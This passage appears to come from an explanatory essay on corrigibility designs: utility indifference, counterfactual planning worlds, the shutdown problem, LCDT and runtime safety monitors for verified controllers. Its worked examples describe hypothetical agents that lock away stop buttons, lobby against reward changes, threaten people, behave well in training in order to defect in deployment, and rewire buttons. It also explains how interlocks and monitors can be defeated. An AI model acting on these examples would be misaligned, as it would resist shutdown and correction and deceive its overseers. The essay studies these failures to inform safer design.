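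To remove the temptation, the designers let Z be the event that nobody checks the customer, and give the robot zero reward whenever Z happens. The robot cannot influence Z because the checks are random. Only the rewards from checked customers now matter to it.

| What the robot does at the door | Average over all customers | Average over checked customers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wristbands to those who look old enough | 149/300 | 1/6 |
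| Gives everyone a wristband | 99/100 | 0 |
| Asks everyone for identification | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Once somebody has checked a customer, only an adult keeps the wristband, so handing out wristbands freely brings fines and no extra sales. The robot therefore goes back to judging by appearances. It judges no better than before, and about one customer in six is still a teenager with a wristband.

The robot knows throughout that 99 customers in 100 go unchecked. A robot that believed every customer was checked would behave the same way at first. But it would be fined for only about one customer in 300, so if it learned from its fines, it would conclude that it misjudged that many, when it actually misjudges one in three.

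### Signals that might have been overwritten

The concert robot still has a reason to serve drinks properly because it never learns that a particular customer went unchecked. If a lamp lit up over every unchecked customer, the robot would know that its reward for that customer was zero whatever it did, and would have no reason to pour a drink or refuse one. Stuart Armstrong has described a setting in which an agent can see the event happen and still have a reason to act sensibly.

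An AI can be designed to plan as if a second AI will never switch on, even though it fully expects the signal that switches it on to get through. The signal is a particular code of 100 binary digits, and the second AI erases itself if it receives any other. The code travels along a wire through a noisy gas and nearly always arrives intact, but there is a minute chance that the random motion of the molecules will replace it with another signal. Armstrong calls such an accident a thermodynamic miracle. The first AI's utility is constant across all worlds without a miracle, so it plans only for worlds with one. In those worlds, the digits that arrive are random and match the code only about once in 10³⁰ times, so the second AI almost never switches on.

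The code arrives, as the first AI predicted. That AI still cares only about worlds with a miracle, and only one kind of miracle fits what it has seen, in which the noise erased the code and then, by coincidence, wrote exactly the same code again. This is extremely improbable but possible, so the first AI plans as if it had happened. Because the second AI is switched on in that world too, the first AI starts taking it into account. The designers know that the signal simply got through, so the miracle is a false one.

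The first AI knows in advance that it will reverse course, but this gives it no reason to do so early. Suppose it can spend the night before the signal either writing instructions for the second AI, which would be worth 1,000 if that AI switches on, or doing a small job worth 1 if it doesn't. Let ε be the probability of a miracle. The instructions are worth about ε × 10⁻³⁰ × 1,000 to the first AI, and the job is worth about ε. It does the small job, even though it correctly predicts that the second AI will be running without instructions in the morning. In almost all the worlds where the instructions would have been useful, the first AI's utility is fixed, so writing them would gain it nothing.

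An agent that really believed something with probability one would behave differently over time. *JFK was not assassinated* describes an agent with a prior of zero on President Kennedy's assassination. Before the shooting, it would have sent his guards home. Afterwards, it would have concluded that the films were fake and the body was a double's. But as the years passed and no conspirator confessed, it would learn to expect each new piece of evidence to favour the official story. It might finally decide that the gunman missed and that Kennedy's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes. By then, its predictions would be almost the same as everyone else's, so a designer who had hoped to control it through its false belief would have little control left.

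The same essay explains why Armstrong's designs rely on noise. Designers want the supposed event to change what the agent expects afterwards without changing what it thinks happened before. An agent that acts as if nobody will read its message might otherwise look for the most likely reason, such as a war that has killed all the readers, and write a message suited to wartime. If random noise determines whether the message gets through, the world before that moment can be the same either way. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, recommended a quantum measurement, whose probability would stay constant however much the AI learned. If the AI could work out beforehand that one outcome was impossible, it might have to divide zero by zero.

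### An Oracle whose answers nobody reads

The unread message has a practical use. An Oracle is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions, but it can still affect the world through people who read the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an Oracle that answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. Occasionally, a random mechanism hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the Oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. It cannot earn anything by manipulating its readers, because it has readers only when its reward is already fixed at zero. (A later design, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), hides the answer only in the model the Oracle uses for planning.)

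Such an Oracle predicts what would happen if people did not see its prediction, which can differ from what does happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network predicts 6, and if people read that prediction, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. An ordinary Oracle could have been right by predicting 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 is 10.5, but its prediction would have caused part of that profit.

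The design also limits the questions people can ask. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. And if people responded to a hidden answer by putting the same question to a second Oracle, the first might predict a world in which they read the second one's answer, because it assumes only that nobody reads its own.

### Bad bets and missing precautions

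Effective disbelief makes an agent easy to exploit. A swindler could offer the first AI in the wire example a bet in which it wins one cent if the second AI stays off and loses everything it owns if the second AI switches on. The first AI knows it will almost certainly lose, but because it counts only the worlds with a miracle, it accepts unless it owns more than about 10²⁸ dollars. The loss doesn't change its utility, but its owners lose their money. Designers could forbid betting, but many ordinary decisions have the same structure. An agent indifferent to worlds with a fire has no reason to buy an extinguisher and will sell the one it has.

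Designers have mostly wanted indifference for the off-switch, where a lack of precautions is especially awkward. In 2010, Armstrong gave the example of an AI surrounded by explosives, with a person holding the detonator in case the AI turned against people. An AI that wanted to survive would first deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI valued being blown up as much as succeeding, it would probably skip this step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail, and the person could still use the detonator.

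A constant reward cannot achieve this, because the AI can influence whether the person presses the button. Utility indifference instead gives the AI compensation that varies with its actions. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a, sees whether somebody has pressed its shutdown button and then acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, for its work and a shutdown utility function, U_S, that rewards shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus

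f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The second term cancels what the agent expects from shutting down, and the first replaces it with what the agent would expect from carrying on. Pressed or not, the agent expects the same, so it will not give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press. Once somebody presses the button, f(a) is already settled, and the agent can only improve its result by shutting down well.

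Soares and colleagues prove that, until then, the agent acts exactly as if it believed nobody would press the button. Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The following numbers are illustrative. Software that ignores the shutdown button is worth 100 for the agent's normal work, and software that obeys it is worth 99.99 because it takes slightly longer to write. If the machinery keeps running after a shutdown, the result is a disaster, which U_S values at −1,000,000.

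| | Software ignores the button | Software obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 100 | 99.99 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Compensation, f(a) | 1,000,100 | 99.99 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 99.99 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. A disaster a thousand times worse would only increase the compensation. For the same reason, the agent would not sacrifice even a little of its work to repair a broken shutdown button or to make sure that a successor obeys one. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes a similar case, in which an AI coordinates drones and makes no arrangements for landing them safely. When somebody presses the button, the AI will try to land them, but it may no longer be able to.

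Soares and colleagues found a stranger problem in a case where the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could also build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation after a press is also 10, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. By the same reasoning, it could buy a lottery ticket and arrange to be shut down unless the ticket wins.

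The arm is attractive only because the agent can influence the button, so using an event the agent could not influence would remove this problem. It would not fix the building-site software, because an agent that ignored the worlds where the button is pressed would not prepare for them, even if only a random device could press it.

Some researchers have looked for a form of indifference that leaves the agent a reason to prepare. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, in which the agent plans for both a shutdown instruction and its absence, with weights that its own actions cannot change. With equal weights, the obedient software scores 99.99 + 0 and the other software 100 − 1,000,000, so the agent writes the obedient software. But it still has no incentive to keep its overseers well informed, and they may never give an instruction that they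 would have given had they known more. An agent that can edit itself may also lose nothing by deleting any such compensation.

How much the neglect of the button matters depends partly on what designers require of the agent. Soares and colleagues want an agent that tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats repair as a separate requirement and asks only for an agent that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise does its job competently. An indifferent agent comes closer to meeting this narrower standard, but it cannot obey a request it never receives because the button is broken.

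### Finding out what the agent believes

Theorem 13 covers everything the agent does, including what it says. Suppose its designers ask the agent in the coin bet for the probability of heads, and reward it with the score −(x − p)², where p is its answer and x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An ordinary agent does best by giving its true estimate, 0.5. An agent that gets a constant reward after heads cares about its score only after tails, so it answers 0, just as an agent certain of tails would. These last two agents may behave differently once the coin has visibly landed heads, because the agent with the constant reward then has no preference between its actions, while the certain agent has to explain away what it sees or has no defined belief. Until then, the designers can find the first agent's true estimate of 0.5 only in its world model, if they can read it.

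That figure is useful even though the agent does not act on it. The designers of the concert robot could use its world model to estimate how many teenagers will get a drink, and then decide whether to check more customers. If they no longer want the robot to be indifferent, they can restore its original reward, and it will already have the right probabilities. A robot that had spent months believing that every customer was checked would also have to unlearn whatever it had concluded about its own eyesight.

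An indifferent agent can have accurate beliefs about Z but has no reason to acquire them. By Theorem 13, it will give up no more for information about worlds with Z than an agent that considers them impossible. Its world model will therefore be accurate about those worlds only if the designers train it on suitable data, whether or not the data help the agent earn reward.

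## Planning in a deliberately false model of the world

An indifferent agent has accurate beliefs and altered rewards. Designers can also leave the rewards alone and alter the model in which the agent plans. Koen Holtman named this method counterfactual planning in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, where he applied it to hypothetical machines that match people at general problem solving. Each time such an agent acts, it goes through four steps:

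1. It adds its latest observation to a record of everything it has observed.
2. Its learning system uses the record to build a prediction function, L, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. L should match the real world as closely as the data allow.
3. It builds a planning world around L and changes one or more connections in it, as its designers specified.
4. It works out which policy would earn the most in the planning world, and performs that policy's first action in the real one.

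What a policy earns is its expected total reward,

U = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Holtman calls the real surroundings the learning world, because the agent's record comes from there.

Experience cannot undo the designers' change, because the agent makes it again at every step, after that step's learning. Holtman illustrates this with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds up the numbers. He draws a second model, identical except that the red die has a 6 on every side. A computer could store both models, predict real games with the first and choose its bets with the second. A million real throws would make the first model more accurate, but the red die in the second would still have a 6 on every side.

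In Holtman's simplest design, the agent plans as if the world will end after N steps, although it will go on acting after that. It never starts a project whose benefits would come only after N steps, so overseers can interpret its actions more easily, and a mistake in its reward function about the distant future does no immediate harm. Holtman adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

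### A stop button with no effect in the planning world

Holtman's safety-interlock agent has two modes, "go" and "stop". In go mode it performs the best action from its planning world, and in stop mode it does nothing. It switches permanently to stop mode if somebody presses the stop button, if it has run longer than a set time, or if U rises above a limit, U_max. The planning world includes the button but not the mode, so the agent can correctly predict that a technician will press the button, but it plans as if it could keep working afterwards.

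Suppose the can-collecting robot gathers 10 cans an hour over an eight-hour day, and a technician will press its button after four hours. The robot could spend the first hour locking the button away. The table shows how many cans the robot would expect to collect.

| | Only collects cans | Locks the button away first |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate planning world | 40 | 70 |
| Holtman's planning world | 80 | 70 |

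If its planning world were accurate, the robot would lock the button away and gain 30 cans. In Holtman's planning world, locking the button away means 10 fewer cans, so the robot collects cans until the technician stops it. This robot is wrong only about what the press will do to it, and only while it is planning, whereas a robot with an extreme prior against the press would also have to be wrong about what the technician will do.

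The limit on U guards against a sudden jump in the agent's abilities, which could leave its overseers no time to reach the button. Following Bertrand Russell's 1938 book on power, Holtman treats the ability to achieve one's goals as a measure of power, whether that ability comes from intelligence or resources. The planning world leaves out this interlock too, so the agent has no reason to keep its expected reward below the limit.

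A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will remove its interlocks, because they stand in the way of its reward. Holtman replies that this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward function R, and the interlocks do not stand in its way. If somebody insists on describing the real agent as a maximiser too, its reward function is

R^π = 1 if the agent does what its policy π prescribes, and 0 otherwise,

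and removing the interlocks would not increase that. Any behaviour at all is rational by this standard, as Holtman points out, so the formula cannot show that the agent is safe. It does show that the objection needs more than an appeal to rationality. An objector has to find a reason, inside the planning world, for the agent to interfere with the button.

### Reasons to block the button anyway

Holtman found such a reason himself. Suppose the agent is rewarded for making paperclips and considers threatening to kill everyone who does not help. The people in the planning world are models of real people, so they believe the button works and will try to press it before giving in. The threat is therefore more effective if the agent blocks the button first. If the agent predicts that its overseers would always reach the button first, it has no reason to try. If it expects to block the button in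 time, its plan may be so promising that U exceeds U_max, and the agent then stops before taking the first step. If U does not exceed U_max, the agent has become dangerous.

The agent could also damage an interlock by accident, through a random exploratory action or because L is wrong. For example, the robot might wrongly learn that pressing the button also sets off an alarm that empties the office. The planning world would then contain fewer cans after a press, so the robot would have a reason to guard the button. An accurate L would give it the same reason if the button really did set off the alarm. Holtman considers it impossible to prove that such risks are zero and recommends several independent safeguards.

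A subtler error would reintroduce the truth into the planning world. The designers specify that world's outline by hand, but L is learned, and it might include a model of the agent's own computer. If the robot read its design documents on the internet, it could form a version of L in which the computer passes commands to the arm only until somebody presses the button. This version would fit the robot's records perfectly, because a stopped robot never issues a command that would show otherwise. The robot would then have rebuilt the missing mode inside L, much as Yudkowsky's AI might rebuild a model of the basement, and it would again gain by guarding the button.

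Holtman expects good learning systems to avoid errors of this type, because they prefer compact hypotheses and because random exploration shows them what their actions do. But a stopped robot doesn't explore, so here the preference for compact hypotheses would have to be enough on its own.

### A reward function that people can replace

Designers are unlikely to write a good reward function on the first attempt. Holtman imagines owners who want a machine to make people happy and first reward it for the number of people who smile. When the machine starts handing out drugs that make people smile, the owners want to stop counting people who have taken the drugs. Holtman gives the agent an input terminal through which its owners can send it a new reward function at any time.

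In his notation, i_t is the reward function that the terminal sends at time t, and x_t is the state of everything else. The reward at time t is i_t(x_t, x_{t+1}). The initial function, i₀, counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at every step whatever happens. Entering the function takes one step, during which the agent makes no paperclips.

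An agent with an accurate planning world expects nothing in the first step and 10^10000 in the next, so it enters the function. It would fight people who stood in its way even if it had only a 1% chance of getting past them, because 1% of 10^10000 is 10^9998.

To remove this motive, Holtman reroutes the arrows in the planning world so that i₀ determines every reward, replacing i_t(x_t, x_{t+1}) with i₀(x_t, x_{t+1}). The agent can still predict that the terminal would send the new function, but no reward in the planning world depends on that function. The table compares the two actions over two steps, with γ = 0.9 and 10 clips made in the second step.

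| | Makes 10 clips | Enters the huge function |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate planning world | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0 + 0.9 × 10^10000 |
| Rerouted planning world | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The agent makes clips, and it plans as if the function that sets this goal will last forever. If its owners later send it a different function, it reads that function at the next step and plans as if the new one will last forever. The agent therefore always believes, falsely, that its goal will never change, but its owners can still change the goal.

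Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, had already designed an agent that behaves in the same way, using compensating rewards instead of an altered planning world. He tested it in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people change their minds and use the terminal to make petrol cars worth −2. In each step it can build 10 cars of either type, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby against the change. The agent loses 2 points by lobbying but gains 10 if it delays the change by a full step, because it earns 20 points from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones.

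Without the compensating rewards, the agent lobbied at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried, and at the highest levels people never changed its function. The agent that had the compensating rewards never lobbied. It built petrol cars for six steps, then received the new function and built electric cars for the rest of the simulation.

### Planning for a future that will not come

The same agent invests badly. In another version of the simulation, it can pause production once to build extra equipment, which raises its output from 10 petrol cars a step to 16. When the opportunity came just before people changed the reward function, Holtman's agent built the equipment and then never used it. The agents without the compensating rewards built it only if they could make up the lost production in time.

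Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness. He compares it to a government agency that keeps approving solar subsidies until a new policy takes effect, even if its staff know the subsidies don't work. Companies also do this deliberately. A project team may list cancellation as a risk and then declare it out of scope, so that the team spends no time lobbying managers to keep the project alive.

Neglected maintenance can do more lasting harm. In a third simulation, the equipment for electric cars breaks permanently at step 10 unless the agent services it at step 3. The blind agent skips the service because it doesn't expect to need that equipment. After the change, it builds electric cars for three steps and then can't build anything. The agent that lobbied against the change did service the equipment, since it foresaw that it would lose in the end. A penalty for letting the equipment break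 corrects the blind agent's behavior, but to set one, designers have to know in advance what they will need later.

The terminal may also be at risk. Rerouting the arrows makes the agent indifferent to the terminal's signal, but the terminal's metal is part of x, and the agent can turn metal into paperclips. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying the agent with scrap metal and spare parts closer by. The designers do not write L themselves, so they have to make these changes in the real world and rely on the agent to learn about them.

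### Imaginary people with a broken terminal

In the planning world, the agent keeps following its present reward function after the modelled people have sent it a new one, so to them the terminal seems broken. Holtman simulated an agent that models their reaction correctly. In that model, the people send the new function, watch the factory go on building petrol cars for three steps, find that the terminal still has no effect and attack the factory, disabling the equipment for petrol cars.

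The real people would have no reason to attack, because their terminal works. But the agent plans for the attack, and delaying the new function would delay the attack, so the agent again has a motive to lobby. In the simulation, it lobbied when its lobbying power was between 0.4 and 0.8, where a power of 1 means that one act of lobbying causes one step of delay. It did not lobby at 0.3 or below, or at 1 or above. The upper limit probably exists because a powerful agent expects to be able to hold off the attack later, so it does not try to influence the original decision. Holtman found it encouraging that more powerful agents behaved better, but the result is less encouraging because the simulated agent had only one way to manipulate people.

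This makes some obvious precautions risky. If designers can read and edit the agent's planning world, they might give the people in it powerful weapons so that the agent would expect to lose a fight. Holtman warns that this could make the input-terminal agent more dangerous, because those people may attack it because its terminal is broken. He suggests instead deleting some of the real people's weapons from the planning world, so that the agent does not prepare for them. The stop button is already a weapon that the agent does not prepare for.

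An interlock that is missing from the planning world can also serve as bait. Suppose the agent's reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips, and alarms around the sensor reduce the reward if the agent breaks in. The agent might find an easy way to fool the alarms. Holtman would add a separate button, behind alarms with a smaller penalty, that gives more reward than the agent could gain by tampering with the sensor. An agent that can fool alarms should go for this button first, because its planning world includes the button's reward but leaves out the interlock that shuts the agent down when it presses the real button.

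### Cutting the links to other agents

The threats and the imagined attack both arise because people in the planning world react to what the agent does. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) propose removing those reactions. Ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best causal consequences. Lonely CDT (LCDT) does the same after changing the agent's causal model. It cuts the last link in every path from the agent's decision to anyone else's decision or to the agent's own later decisions, so that in the model the agent's action can't affect any of them.

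The aim is to prevent deception without having to define it. Deceiving someone is normally worthwhile only if it changes what that person does, and an LCDT agent plans as if it could not influence that person's actions.

After a cut, the agent still needs some prediction of the other person's behaviour. It gets one by averaging over its own possible actions, using a fixed prior p(a) for how likely it is to take each action a:

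P(h) = Σ P(h | a) p(a),

where h is the other person's decision. Suppose a person will open a door with probability 0.9 if the agent asks and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the agent's prior gives each of its two actions a probability of 0.5. The averaged probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the agent uses this figure whether it asks or not. If asking takes any effort, it will stand in front of the door and say nothing. Shimi and Hubinger admit that their agent cannot even ask a person to open a door.

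An agent that learns from people's approval has a similar problem. Approval is a human decision, so an LCDT agent treats it as fixed and rates all its possible answers as equally good. In a comment on the LCDT essay, Holtman identified LCDT as a form of counterfactual planning and noted that it would make an agent ignore any reward a person hands out. If the reward came from a sensor, the agent could still do its job and would have much less reason to manipulate bystanders.

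### Failing on purpose

Shimi and Hubinger test LCDT on a set of small problems. In the simplest, a person chooses one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent gets 1 point for making the same choice. The agent's choice does not affect the person's, so LCDT has no causal link to cut, and the agent picks the more likely action.

Iterated imitation adds a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The agent plays several rounds, and in all but the last it knows what the person will choose. In the last round, the person chooses at random unless the agent has answered every earlier round wrongly, in which case the person copies the agent. The last round is also worth much more than the others, say 100 points compared with 1 point for each of nine earlier rounds. An agent that answers the earlier rounds correctly gets 9 points from them and expects 50 from the last,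 for a total of 59. An agent that gets all nine wrong on purpose is certain to get 100.

A CDT agent therefore fails nine times and collects its reward in the tenth round. With nine ordinary rounds, it would do this whenever the last round was worth more than 18. An LCDT agent plans as if its early answers could not influence the person's last choice or its own later answers. Under that assumption, a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one is worth nothing, so it gives nine correct answers.

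The equivalent failure in practice would be an AI that behaves well in training in order to misbehave afterwards. Another problem represents this with an agent that can't tell whether an overseer is present. If it defects, meaning that it does what it wants, it gets 1 point in training and the overseer stops it. In deployment, defecting earns 4 points. If it cooperates in training, it moves on and forgets where it was, and if it always cooperates it gets nothing. With one decision in training and one in deployment, an agent that cooperates with probability p expects

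(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p),

which is highest when p is 3/8. The best plan is thus to cooperate some of the time in the hope of reaching deployment. An LCDT agent cuts the link to the overseer, so what it does in training seems to make no difference, while defecting in deployment is plainly worth 4 points. It always defects. Shimi and Hubinger count this as success, because developers can see the bad behaviour during training and correct it.

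The cut has to be complete, because an agent that can consider its effect on even one further decision cheats at iterated imitation again. Cutting the links between other people too would be a mistake, since the agent could no longer understand how they influence each other.

Shimi and Hubinger mainly want to use LCDT for imitation, to get an agent to give the answer that HCH would give. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question by consulting many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The agent's score depends only on whether its answer matches, so it doesn't have to influence anybody. A CDT agent that simulated HCH might alter the simulation to make its answers easier to predict. An LCDT agent would see no benefit in this, because it believes it can't influence the simulated people's decisions.

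### Whether the agent would notice the lie

Critics call the removal of causal links a lie and expect a capable agent to stop believing it. In the discussion of the LCDT essay, a commenter named Steve argued that the same reasoning that let an agent build a causal model would also show it where links were missing. Another commenter suspected that LCDT would hold only up to some level of intelligence, because the idea that one can influence others is so natural to learn.

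Hubinger replied that an LCDT agent knows perfectly well that the links exist. It learns from an accurate model, in which its actions do affect people, and cuts the links only when it makes a decision. On this view, the cut describes what the agent cares about. It wants good results, but gives no weight to results that it would bring about through other agents. Someone who wants to show that it will abandon LCDT has to show that abandoning LCDT looks attractive to an LCDT agent. It does not, because LCDT also cuts the links from self-modification to later decisions. (Successors built by other means are a separate problem.)

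This seems right for a program written to follow LCDT. More evidence cannot remove the cut, just as it cannot put ordinary numbers back on Holtman's red die. But if a network was only trained until it behaved like an LCDT agent, its developers would have to find out whether it cuts the links at all or behaves that way for some other reason, and nobody has shown how to do this.

The agent's predictions also remain strange if the cut is called a preference. Joe Collman, another commenter, described an LCDT agent that can either make small talk with somebody flying a kite or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or wave their arms angrily, and the agent's prior gives each a probability of 1/3. The agent assumes it cannot influence the person's decision, so if it burns the kite, it must still expect, with probability 2/3, that the person will steer a kite that no longer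 exists. Holtman imagined the person in the agent's planning world miming flying a kite. He added that the calculation would always produce some answer, but that bad inputs could make the answer useless or dangerous.

Holtman's own planning worlds are less odd in this respect. They describe an agent whose computer runs different software, while the rest of the world behaves as usual. Such an agent could exist. The people in these worlds act sensibly, given that their buttons and terminals don't work.

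Collman worried more about side effects. An LCDT agent would accept any amount of harm that reached people through their own decisions in exchange for the smallest gain by another route. It might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its later self will act the same way whatever it does now. Hubinger accepted this, writing that LCDT was meant to produce an agent that never deceives, and that an agent that is going to delete itself will do so in training, where its developers can correct it.

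This reply assumes that developers notice the harm. Collman imagined a person about to press button A or button B, and an agent that swaps the buttons' wires. The swap doesn't affect the person's choice, so LCDT permits it. He granted that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, but once the developers had corrected every trick they noticed, only the tricks they had missed would remain. The developers could then end up deceived even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone. Shimi replied that LCDT was only meant to make an agent reveal its bad incentives in training, and that he did not know how developers should then correct them.

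### Long plans and unlabelled people

Cutting the links to an agent's own later decisions damages its ability to plan. Suppose the agent can lay the foundations of a paperclip factory today at a cost of 1 and finish the factory tomorrow for a gain of 10. It treats tomorrow's decision as fixed by its prior, so if the prior gives a probability q that it will finish, it values laying the foundations at 10q − 1. If q is 0.05, it never starts, although it would certainly finish if it started. If q is 0.9, it starts, and so it is making long-term plans again.

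Shimi and Hubinger do not say where this prior should come from, and Shimi acknowledged in the discussion that he didn't know. Holtman expected LCDT to do badly on ordinary tasks with many steps, and how badly would depend on the prior. Designers could choose a prior that rules out long plans, but Steve pointed out that thinking also takes many steps. An agent that expected to do nothing after the next tenth of a second would have no reason to gather information or work through a problem.

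LCDT also depends on the agent correctly labelling which parts of its causal model are agents, because it cuts the links to those agents' decisions. Shimi and Hubinger admit that if the agent modelled a person as a collection of non-agent mechanisms, LCDT would allow it to deceive that person. It might conclude that it can't influence the technician, but that certain sounds reliably cause the technician's nervous system to open the door. They suggest training the agent to label things as people do, since people tend to see agents even where there are none. Holtman's designs avoid this problem because the designers decide where the stop button and the terminal's signal enter the planning world. The learning system doesn't have to identify them, though it still has to learn the rest of the model correctly.

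Labeling things as agents causes problems even in LCDT's intended use, which is simulating HCH. The simulation requires a model of people who think and consult each other. If an LCDT agent labels parts of its own simulation as agents, it will misjudge how its adjustments to the simulation affect them. Collman pointed out this problem, and Hubinger agreed that it was real. Hubinger hoped that the agent could simulate people without creating any agents inside itself, but acknowledged that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

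Later in 2021, Hubinger, writing as evhub, called LCDT a proof of concept in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. He argued that it showed how a system could be built to only imitate HCH, but that it was too unnatural to be the final solution because it required specifying what an agent is. Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that if an AI designs tiny machines that do something useful over hours and days, then something in the system has reasoned about distant consequences, whatever its parts look like.

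Hubinger replied that the imitator may reason about the distant future, as long as its only goal is to match what HCH would do next. Other commenters thought this moved the danger into HCH. Hubinger agreed that an agent that imitates something deceptive will be deceptive, and that developers must therefore choose something honest for it to imitate. He expected HCH to be safe, but probably not capable enough for the most demanding tasks.

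## Invariants built into model-based planners

Holtman's planning worlds are deliberately false, whereas engineers who build planners for cars and water tanks usually want a model accurate enough to prove things about. They often prove an invariant, a property that holds in every state the system can reach. A planner can use an invariant as a belief that certain states are impossible, so that it never considers them, or as a constraint that forbids actions that might lead to those states.

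### States the planner never considers

In classical planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. Suppose a robot works in an office with ten rooms, and the planner describes the robot's position with ten facts, from "the robot is in room 1" to "the robot is in room 10". Each fact can be true or false, which makes 1,024 combinations, but only ten are possible because the robot is always in exactly one room. Planning researchers call two facts mutually exclusive, or mutex, if they can never both be true.

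The planner can prove this by induction. The robot starts in one room, and the only action that affects its position makes one room's fact false and another's true. So if the robot was in exactly one room before an action, it is in exactly one room after it. The proof is most useful to planners that search backwards from the goal, because they keep generating situations in which the robot would have to be in the kitchen and the hall at once. A planner that has the mutex facts discards these immediately. Many planners also replace the ten facts with a single variable that has ten values, so they cannot represent a robot in two rooms, just as Nardo's network with the upper triangle could not represent an older sister.

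Such a belief speeds up the search and does no harm as long as the planner's list of actions is complete. By the same induction, the can-collecting robot could prove that every can is on the floor, in the gripper or in the bin. If a cleaner then takes a can home, the robot has no state for a can that is anywhere else, so it must count the can as in one of the three places and may keep planning to pick it up.

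### A car and its braking distance

A car's braking distance shows how an invariant works as a constraint. A car moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it by B every second, needs v/B seconds to stop. Its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it travels v²/2B. It can avoid hitting a stationary obstacle if it always keeps

gap ≥ v²/2B.

A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of at least 400/16, or 25 m, to stop. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same inequality in a computer-checked proof. The proof shows that the inequality holds at the start, that every cycle of the controller preserves it, and that a car that satisfies it has not hit anything.

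To preserve the inequality, the controller has to look ahead. Suppose it makes a decision every tenth of a second and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s². If the car accelerated until the next decision, it would travel 2.01 m, reach 20.2 m/s, and then need 25.5 m to stop. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap is at least about 27.5 m, and keeping a steady speed only if it is at least 27 m. With a gap of 26 m, the controller has to brake even though the car still satisfies the inequality.

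A planner that used the inequality as a belief would have no plan for a gap of 15 m, because the belief would rule out such a gap. If another vehicle pulled in at that distance and stopped, the planner would have to misinterpret its sensor readings. A planner that uses the inequality as a constraint can represent the short gap. It has no action that would satisfy the constraint again in time, but it can still brake as hard as possible.

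The constraint does contain a belief, though, that B is 8 m/s². On ice, the brakes might manage only 4 m/s², and the car would need a gap of 50 m. If the car starts braking 25 m from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at the square root of 400 − 2 × 4 × 25, which is about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The proof is still valid under the assumption that B is 8, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop in time on ice.

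### Checking the model against the road

A proof about a model can protect a real car only if the car behaves as the model describes. Fulton and Platzer check this with ModelPlex, an algorithm that turns a verified model into two checks that run while the system operates. The controller monitor accepts a proposed action only if the verified controller could have chosen it in the current state. The model monitor accepts the resulting state only if the model's equations allow it to follow from the previous state and the action taken. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proves that both checks match the model.

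The action can then come from a neural network that nobody understands. As long as the controller monitor screens the network's choices and the model is right, the proof covers the network too. The model monitor tests whether the model is right. If the car brakes for a tenth of a second from 20 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 19.2 m/s. On ice, the speedometer shows 19.6 m/s, so the monitor rejects the model.

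The car then needs a backup system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a self-driving car whose monitors check the assumptions in its world model during the journey and trigger a backup system if those assumptions fail. The backup system has fewer safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions. Here, the backup system might assume that B is 4 and slow the car until the gap is long enough.

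The monitor can also raise the alarm too late. If the car first brakes 25 m from the obstacle, it detects the ice with 23 m left and needs 48 m to stop. While it cruises at a steady speed, its observations are the same on ice as on a dry road, so, like the obedient dogmatic robot, it gets no evidence against its false belief. To detect the ice in time, it would have to test the brakes earlier or get a warning from another source, such as a thermometer.

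### Several models, each with its own proof

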